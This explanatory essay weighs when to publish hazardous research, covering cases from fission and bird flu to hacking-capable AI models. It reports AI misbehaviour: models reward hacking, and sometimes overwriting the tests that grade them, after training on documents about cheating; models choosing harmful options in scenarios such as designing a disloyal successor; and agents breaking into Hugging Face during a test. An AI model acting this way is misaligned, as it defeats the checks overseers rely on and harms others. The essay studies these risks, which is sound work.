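| A flaw in software | Usually, and quickly | An automatic update |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by giving up master keys | Changing locks by hand, building by building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine | Developing a vaccine or treatment and getting it to people |
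| How to enrich uranium | There is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | Preventing its use |
| How to imitate someone's voice | Only partly | Checking calls, or no longer trusting familiar voices |

A design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons. Voice imitation is also hard to defend against. In one fraud, criminals used AI to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, so this habit is harder to change than software. Programs that detect imitations might help, but they could require monitoring people's calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade them.

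Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, and two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary and don't estimate the fraction. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, which may justify publication even when it makes misuse somewhat easier. Their framework is more useful for working out what to ask about a particular finding than for classifying AI research as a whole.

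### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If the splitting atom released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and delay publishing them.

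Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first proposal with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that science depended on publication. In March, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi still wanted to publish but accepted the majority's wish to delay.

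Szilard and his friends then won support from leading physicists in Britain, a group in Washington, and the editor of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. It had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it decided to publish an estimate of how many. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team expected to lose credit, and perhaps funding for nuclear power, if others published first. As far as the French knew, the plan for secrecy came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the French more easily. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had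 already made the same discovery as the French, so it no longer seemed to be a secret.

That one refusal ended the plan, and Columbia published as well. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist warned his own government. Fermi had seen little point in silence once the French had published, while the French thought others would publish if they didn't. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is meant to avoid this problem, but asking it would have helped only if the two groups had trusted each other.

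Szilard had more success keeping results secret in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. A senior colleague got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Louis Turner, at Princeton, delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

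In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones only to a few researchers. The government took no part. The physicists intended to publish the sensitive papers eventually, and Turner's appeared in 1946.

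Historians agree that the 1939 attempt failed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, says that publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that their authors withheld. Weart thinks the secrecy of 1940 may have mattered a great deal. German scientists measured carbon and wrongly decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart says only that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because nobody can know how far the Germans would have got with carbon.

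The physicists were more successful at hiding one difficult measurement than a discovery that several laboratories were about to make. But they also kept the measurement from British scientists working on reactors, who thought carbon was an unlikely choice as well. The attempt to hide the measurement also succeeded because Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

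### Bird flu, 2011 and 2012

Virologists faced a harder choice because health officials wanted to use the findings that others wanted to restrict. By 2011 the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported making altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research.

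In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see the details would still get them. But no system existed for deciding who qualified, and officials couldn't set one up quickly.

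Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The details stayed unpublished for at most about six months after the board's recommendation. The restriction was never complete, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference and reviewers and officials had read the papers. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

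Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but this is weak evidence that publication was wise, because even a serious risk would probably not have led to an attack yet. The expected benefit is also hard to measure. Supporters hoped that health officials would look for the same mutations in wild viruses, but a mutation that is dangerous in a ferret experiment may not have the same effect in a different strain that infects people.

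In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, founding members of the advisory board recall that well-informed people often couldn't agree in such debates because they weighed risks and benefits differently. Once a journal has a paper, the only choice left is who may read it. The board members recommend asking hard questions earlier, before a dangerous experiment begins, including whether it addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat.

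### Mirror life, 2022 to 2024

Hiding a danger doesn't help if well-meaning researchers are on course to create it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and most of the viruses and predators that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't attack it. Nobody has made one, and scientists think it could take another 10 to 30 years.

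In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. That year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks that included mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt explained his fears over dinner to David Relman of Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled by them, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

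Open Philanthropy then brought together immunologists, plant biologists and some of the scientists trying to make mirror cells. The New York Times (2024) reports that they spent weeks searching the literature for evidence that would prove them wrong and found none. The scientists kept their concerns within a growing circle of experts for almost three years after that dinner. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, and called for a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism.

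Secret ideas usually get no competent criticism, but this private stage included people with a strong reason to find a mistake, since their own research was at stake. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work on mirror cells along with her colleagues.

The scientists published for two main reasons. As Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* explains, they expected well-intentioned research to produce mirror life eventually if nobody raised the alarm. They also thought that making a mirror bacterium would take many skilled people, years of work and a lot of money, so for now a warning would give little help to anyone who wanted to do harm. The scientists and funders who could stop the work were best able to act on the warning.

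George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, seemed less sure about the obstacles. He said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published research. If he is right, the obstacles may be lower than the technical report suggests, but staying silent would also have offered less protection. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin, who was not part of the group, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising the alarm so early.

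*Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that the British government's science office held an expert meeting the month after the warning and that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. According to the record of the British meeting, scientists won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life is created. Nobody can therefore safely test whether the warning was right.

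### Proteins designed by AI, 2023 to 2025

Scientists found a way past DNA screening, a weakness that others could partly fix. In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop with David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to redesign the toxin ricin so that its genetic code looked different but the protein might still work. According to The Tech (2025), they sent the sequences to four DNA suppliers, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

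Borrowing a practice from computer security, they worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and officials on better screening software, and waited to publish until suppliers had widely adopted it. The full study tested more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

Even then the journal didn't print everything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of managed access, in which a finding is published but only vetted people get its hazardous details. The system sorts the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, and state their identity, employer and purpose. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that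 includes a promise of secrecy. The restrictions have no fixed end date, but the nonprofit can release material once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment so that the work won't depend on yearly fundraising.

The bird flu researchers had no such system. Readers could learn about the problem and the solution, while scientists with a good reason could still try to reproduce the work. The project is known to have improved screening, though the patch still misses a small fraction of the variants. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, praised the project but pointed out that nobody had made the proteins to see whether they would be toxic. Making them might violate treaties against biological weapons. It is therefore uncertain how much danger the project averted.

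Managed access is spreading. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes it for AI systems that could help someone engineer a pathogen. CEPI, which funds the development of vaccines against epidemics, plans stricter identity checks for users of the riskier parts of its new research platform.

Someone still has to judge who is legitimate, and a young scientist at an unknown institution may find that harder to prove than a professor at a famous one. An agreement can also discourage people who would have qualified, as Celera's terms apparently did for the human genome. These barriers could do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal for tiered restrictions on pathogen data and suggests the restrictions might have covered much early research on the coronavirus, including studies of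 which mutations evade antibodies. Vaccine designers needed those studies quickly. A workable system would therefore need a way to approve many users within hours, or to lift restrictions when an outbreak begins.

### AI models that can attack computers

Models that can find and exploit flaws in software don't fit neatly into Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between AI and computer security. Programmers can patch each flaw, but a capable model might find flaws faster than they can patch them. In 2026 some AI companies responded by limiting who could use these abilities.

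OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of hacking ability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, though OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic took a similar approach in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations for defensive work.

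These limits also keep out many defenders, who often need to do what an attacker does. A hospital's security staff might want a model to break into the hospital's network and show them how it got in. If the model refuses, they have to use weaker tools, while a criminal may have stolen the password to an approved account or found another model without such limits. Vetting also tends to favour large organisations, even though a few volunteers maintain some of the software that everyone else relies on.

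How much this matters depends on who can fix the problem. A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update, so giving it early access does a lot of good and requires trusting very few people. When thousands of organisations each have to repair their own systems, restricting the model to a small group leaves most of them without help. It would therefore make sense to give access first to the people who maintain widely used software, then to others as the repairs spread. The companies can't take too long, because the restriction protects people only until another developer releases an equally capable model with fewer limits.

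Vetting users doesn't remove every danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were only supposed to be taking a test. A trustworthy user with full access could set off a similar attack by accident, so a company also has to monitor what the model does for that user.

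## Can publishing AI safety research cause harm?

Most safety research can't be used straight away by a criminal, as a hacking model can, so publishing it would have to cause harm less directly. A company might use a discovery about how AI models work to build a more powerful model. A developer might train a model on published descriptions of AI systems misbehaving, and the model might then misbehave more. A precaution against one of these risks may not reduce the other, though people often discuss them together.

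### Safety findings that help build stronger AI

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, is the usual example of safety work that could make AI more capable. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, two safety researchers set out the arguments for and against publishing it. A discovery could directly show how to make a model more efficient, give a capabilities researcher an idea, or provide a tool that speeds up developers' trial and error.

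The two knew of no attempt to make a model easier to interpret that had also made it more capable. This didn't reassure them much, because they expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities at about the same rate as for safety. The lack of known cases might only mean that it wasn't yet much use for either. If so, the danger will grow as the research starts to succeed.

They still thought most of it should be published, because a hard problem needs many people, and newcomers can't build on work they never see. They advised matching the audience to the risk. A fundamental insight into how models learn should first go to a few trusted people. A method for detecting whether a model has learned a concept is safer, and another example of a known phenomenon is safer still. They told beginners not to worry, since an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to do much harm.

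Other researchers disagreed about whether one more paper helps the small safety field more than the huge capabilities field, as people did again over the 2024 call to publish almost nothing. Publishing helps if it saves safety researchers more months than it brings dangerous AI forward. One forum contributor would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a good trade if developing the tools for this in secret would have taken more than six months longer. It might well have, because software improves when thousands of users report faults and make small changes. A theoretical insight that a few people can develop on their own gains less from publication.

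### What does a citation prove?

The best-known case of spillover began with Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. In December 2022, another team published H3, a design that replaced attention, a standard component of language models, with a state space model, which requires less computation.

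*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* explains why this could matter. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, *n*², with attention, but with *n* log *n* with H3. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 therefore multiplies the work by 10,000 with attention, but by only about 167 with H3.

H3's designers said the research on induction heads had inspired their informal sketch of how a small attention model could solve a memory test. The team behind Hyena, a later design based on H3, wrote that its work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on how existing models work. One of the researchers the Hyena team cited had said he would be pretty surprised if his project turned out to be directly useful for capabilities. He may still have been right, since research can inspire other work without being directly useful to it.

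These citations show that capabilities researchers read interpretability papers and get ideas from them, but not that H3 would have failed or come later without those papers. Its designers were building on research into state space models, which had begun before anyone described induction heads. Measuring the counterfactual effect would require knowing what the designers had already planned and whether another team was close to the same design.

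According to the case study, the two papers probably won't bring advanced AI much closer. In 2023, another researcher said he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models. That judgement is less secure now, because companies including NVIDIA have since released models that combine state space layers with attention. The induction heads research probably had a small influence on that line of work.

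There is broader evidence that studying models helps people improve them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study may have been informal analysis mixed with guesswork and experiment, and the essay cites the improvements as a reason for more such study. So understanding models does spill over into capabilities, but it is much less certain how much safety groups add to what capabilities researchers would find on their own.

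### Publishing what models can do

Test results raise a different problem from interpretability research because they show what a model can do without explaining how it does it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models and later became METR, should share more of its test tasks, its results, and its descriptions of what models did well and badly. He would even include small improvements in AI agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

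His main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little protecting it from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what they believe AI can do. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what the models can do from working with them every day, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

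Christiano accepted that results could attract investment and show researchers what to fix. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as this harm. He said his post was not a complete or convincing argument, and nobody has measured the benefits or the harm. A critic might reply that a rival can learn a lot just from knowing that something works, since this shows which direction to take and helps persuade investors.

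Christiano gave another reason why speeding up progress on agents might do little harm. If hardly anyone works on them now, easy improvements will pile up, and progress will be abrupt once companies start to invest. Making some of those improvements early leaves fewer for later. He guessed that each day gained now would be followed by a slowdown of half a day, and that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those figures, losing one day now and gaining half a day later, at twice the value, cancel out.

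But Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the slowdown ranging from zero to 0.9 days. At 0.9 days, the gain is worth 1.8 days, and at zero, no gain offsets the loss. So we can't tell from this argument whether the effect is good or bad, and Christiano advised against speeding up agents on purpose.

He also expected agents to be fairly safe because they would work in steps that people could read and check. One critic expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by trial and error instead, and much of the progress since 2023 has come from such training. This weakens his case for tolerating faster progress on agents but has little effect on his case for publishing test results, which depends on the danger of being taken by surprise.

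### Could openness make the race more dangerous?

Publishing test results shows where each developer stands, while publishing code and algorithms helps developers who are behind catch up. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if everyone released their code promptly and published freely about their methods. Developers would then differ mainly in their data and computing power, and more of them would be close to the front.

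A close race makes it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose a developer needs six months to finish and test the controls on a very powerful system. If its nearest rival is eight months behind, it can do the work and stay ahead. If the rival is only four months behind, the rival can build such a system first, perhaps without any controls. Bostrom thought that with enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead.

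The same problem arises if safety makes a system less capable. A developer that is far ahead might tolerate a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one until it found a better method, but a developer in a close race could lose its lead by using the slower system.

Bostrom also thought openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its goals seemed desirable to him. His warning about code and algorithms therefore applies to a safety paper only if the paper also helps people build stronger models. He called his analysis preliminary, and we can still only guess how developers would behave in the last stage of a race. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026 despite strong competition, but a short pause is easier than the six months in his example.

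More information doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In a later mathematical model, developers take different risks depending on whether they know one another's capabilities. This knowledge made the race more dangerous only when extra investment in capabilities made winning much more likely. When luck mattered more, it was safer for developers to reveal their capabilities. This gives Christiano's position some support, as long as the results developers share don't also reveal how to build the AI model.

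### How long does a lead last?

If competitors catch up within months, keeping a method secret can't give safety researchers much extra time. The best available measure of this lag compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the best open model available and calculated how long it had been since the best closed model was only about as good.

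For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests. That put it above GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 13 November, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released five days later. By this simple comparison, Kimi was about five months behind.

Epoch AI's four-month average counts an open model as caught up when any lead the closed model has is within the uncertainty of the scores. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking ability and about seven for judging photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects adds that such measures use simple, standard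 set-ups, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools.

None of these figures measures how long a secret lasts. A competitor can match a model without learning how it was made, by finding a different method, training on the model's answers or buying more computers. Conversely, an employee may reveal a trick within a week, but the competitor may need a year to make it work. It is also unclear how large the gap would be if the leading companies published everything. It might be close to zero, which would mean that secrecy accounts for most of their lead.

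Still, a safety group that finds a way to train models faster probably shouldn't expect its silence to delay the rest of the industry for years. Many well-funded teams are looking for the same thing, and some may find it soon. MIRI hoped for much longer delays, which made more sense for its research because few others were working on the same questions.

A model several months behind the best can also make published information more dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The claim that hardly anyone acts on what others publish depends partly on the effort required, which AI is reducing.

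### When models learn from writing about AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. Safety researchers write a good deal of text about AI systems that deceive people. If the pretraining data is full of such text, the model might learn that this is how an AI assistant behaves.

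Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this with reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing what the user wanted. They used an AI model to write two large sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without giving examples to copy. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacked, and in the other it never did. They then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with opportunities to reward hack.

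The largest model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers before this training, in 9.1 per cent after training on documents that said Claude cheats, and in 3.5 per cent after training on documents that said it doesn't. A separate model showed a similar pattern. One mid-sized model didn't cheat more after training on the documents that said Claude cheats, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. With minimal post-training, a model trained on the pro-cheating documents tried to overwrite the test that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set of documents. Fuller post-training reduced this to roughly zero. Some milder effects remained, such as telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. In another experiment, the documents' influence seemed to disappear, then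 returned in the models' reasoning when the researchers began rewarding cheating.

Hu and colleagues called their results preliminary and the amount of text a major limitation. Most of the change appeared after about 59 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process, each about three-quarters of a word. That is equivalent to about 15,000 forum posts of 3,000 words each, all making the same point and used together in training at the end of pretraining. One more post in an ordinary collection of web text would surely have a far smaller effect, though later models may learn more from fewer examples.

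In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal conditions by training models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

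The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a safe and a harmful choice. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers left out the rest to see whether the effect spread.

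| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, situations kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. After both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by at most four percentage points.

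The results for bad examples are harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the harmful option half the time. Rates of 45 and 51 per cent may therefore reflect near-random choice more than a tendency towards harm. The extra bad examples had no effect on the model's behaviour in the situations the researchers had kept back. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. However, Tice and colleagues found that other ways of adding bad examples did leave a lasting increase in harmful choices.

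The filter also removed far more than safety research. It removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, so the improvement doesn't measure how much safety papers contribute. A model's choice between two written answers is easier to measure than its actions as an agent with real tools, but less informative.

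Published text may also affect how a model interprets its own behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved more in other ways. Telling the models in one line of their training instructions that this kind of cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although they still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers hypothesise that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with being a bad AI. If that is right, developers can weaken the association without anyone having to stop writing about cheating.

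### Should researchers keep threat models private?

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm. After the Anthropic experiment, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum considered whether people should send new threat models only to those who could act on them, rather than post them publicly. The contributor decided that most discussion should stay public, except when a threat is new, hard to think of or unusually terrible.

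If safety research were discussed privately, independent researchers would keep working on old problems while the large companies worked on new ones. The field would also lose the criticism that an open forum provides. These losses are fairly certain, whereas a single post probably has a tiny effect on a model.

Another argument against secrecy is that a very intelligent AI would think of any threat by itself. This is a good reason not to worry that a post will give a model an idea, but it doesn't rule out the risk raised by the two experiments, that reading about bad behaviour might make a model more inclined to behave badly even if it could already have thought of that behaviour.

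The experiments give a better reason to keep writing, which is that describing a danger doesn't seem harmful in itself. The documents that reduced cheating mentioned reward hacking about as often as the ones that increased it. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the documents about well-behaved AI also explained why the AI had rejected the harmful choice. The effect depended on whether the text presented the behaviour as normal for an AI. A researcher can describe a threat and also explain what a well-behaved system would do, although one author's choice of words will make little difference to a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

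Developers can do more, because they choose the training text. They could filter out detailed threat models, which people could still read online. Websites could also show some posts only to logged-in users, as someone who works on the forum's software proposed. Some of this text could still reach models because other sites quote and copy posts, and a model that knows little about AI risks may be less useful to safety researchers. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. An author with an unusually alarming threat model could also warn the large developers before publishing so that they could train against it, a simple form of managed access.

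Secrecy makes more sense for the questions in a safety test. If a developer trains a model on a published test for deception, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it, the model may learn to pass the test without becoming more honest. Epoch kept the FrontierMath problems unpublished for a similar reason. A group can explain what its test measures and publish the results while holding back enough questions to run the test again.

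## How can a group decide what to share?

Holding back some test questions is an easy decision, because it costs a group little and publishing them all would ruin the test. More often a group has to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely harm. A simple rule shows which guesses the answer depends on. Share the information when

B + K > p × d × s × H

- B is the benefit of sharing, such as help from readers.
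- K is the cost of keeping the boundary, including the help that colleagues can't give because they don't know.
- p is the chance that someone acts harmfully on the information.
- d is the part of that harm they would not have caused anyway.
- s is the chance that the boundary would hold.
- H is the harm, measured in the same units as B and K.

The right-hand side is the average harm the boundary would prevent. It includes s because a boundary that fails prevents no harm. Two invented cases show how the rule works.

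| | Strategy essay | Weapon detail |
|---|---|---|
| B + K | 5 | 5 |
| p | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm prevented (p × d × s × H) | 0.1 | 250 |
| Decision | Share | Withhold |

Misuse of the weapon detail is a tenth as likely as misuse of the essay, but it would do 10,000 times as much harm. Neither decision is close, because the group should still share the essay if the chance of misuse were 40 per cent, and should still withhold the weapon detail if misuse would do only a tenth of the estimated harm.

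A trick that might make AI training faster is harder to judge. Suppose B + K is again 5, p is 0.3, d is 0.1, s is 0.5 and H is 500. The boundary would prevent 7.5 units of harm, which is more than B + K, so the group should keep the trick to itself. But if competitors are closer to finding the trick than the group thinks, and d is only 0.05, the boundary would prevent only 3.75 units and the group should share it. The decision depends on whether d is 0.1 or 0.05, and nobody can estimate d that precisely.

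The answer also depends on how well the group keeps secrets. If 30 people know the trick and each is 95 per cent reliable, s is 0.21 by Conjecture's formula, and the harm prevented is only about 3. The group would be accepting the drawbacks of a boundary that will probably fail. It could publish, or it could tell only five people. Telling five would raise s to 0.77 and the harm prevented to about 12, but it would also raise K, because fewer colleagues could help.

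The rule is an illustration, not an established method, and its inputs are guesses. Ezell and Richardson, who studied how other fields handle dangerous research in order to advise AI companies, point out that AI findings often do harm in complicated ways, for instance by increasing hype or worsening a race between developers. Such harm has no single culprit, so it is hard to say what p refers to. The person guessing is also usually the one who had the idea, and may overrate it.

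The rule also omits promises and rights. Someone who has agreed to keep a secret can't break the agreement just because the sum comes out at 4 instead of 6, or nobody would confide in them again. A colleague's medical history doesn't belong in the calculation either, since the colleague would bear the harm while others benefited.

### Who gets to decide?

A group whose members usually judge well can still release too much if any member can publish alone. Suppose ten people know the same harmful information, each is free to publish it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

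Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

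Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If all ten people must agree to a release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, the group blocks 40 per cent of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Conjecture also gave every member of a project a veto. In a five-person project, the same error rate would block 23 per cent of good releases before the company consulted outsiders.

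Thresholds between one and ten avoid most of both errors. In this table, "almost never" means less than once in 10,000 cases.

| How many of the ten must agree | Harmful information gets out | Group blocks a good release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost never |
| 2 | 9% | Almost never |
| 6 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 9 | Almost never | 9% |
| 10 | Almost never | 40% |

A simple majority looks nearly perfect here only because the ten people's errors are independent. Members of a small group read the same forums and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always judged alike, every threshold would give an error rate of 5 per cent, and voting wouldn't help. Adding one outsider who relies on different sources may prevent more errors than adding several colleagues.

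A majority vote also makes sense only if the two errors are about equally bad. For a very dangerous finding, a group might require eight votes out of ten and accept that it will block about 1 per cent of good releases, because it can publish a blocked finding later but can't take back a published one.

The obvious remedy is to talk the decision over, but that may require revealing the information in dispute. Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues recommend estimating the value of publishing as if you were the most optimistic of the people who could publish. In their mathematical model, if only one person can publish, that person should do so whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can publish and to 1 if four can, where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimates. A simpler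 method is to imagine a vote among everyone who could publish and follow the likely result.

Deferring to the majority can silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do no good, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others, and suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders.

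Letting more people vote seems the better response. People with access to an organisation's secrets usually work for it, so they are the wrong group to decide whether to reveal its misconduct. They are much better suited to deciding whether to share a dangerous technical detail, because they understand it and outsiders can't vote on it without learning it.

### Rules for everyday use

Few people will do a calculation or hold a vote before sending a message, so groups also need simpler rules. Each rule makes one mistake less likely but another more likely.

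| Rule | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence before calling an idea hazardous | Hiding ideas that are false or already known | Publishing a dangerous idea before anyone has tested it |
| Check potency, then rarity | Worrying about trivial or familiar information | Assuming that everybody knows what you know |
| Ask a trusted outsider | Relying on one person's judgement | Spreading the secret, or giving the outsider a veto |
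| Agree terms before hearing a secret | Finding out too late that two people understood a promise differently | Missing something useful because the speaker says nothing |
| Set an expiry date | Keeping a secret after the reason for it has gone | Releasing something that is still dangerous |

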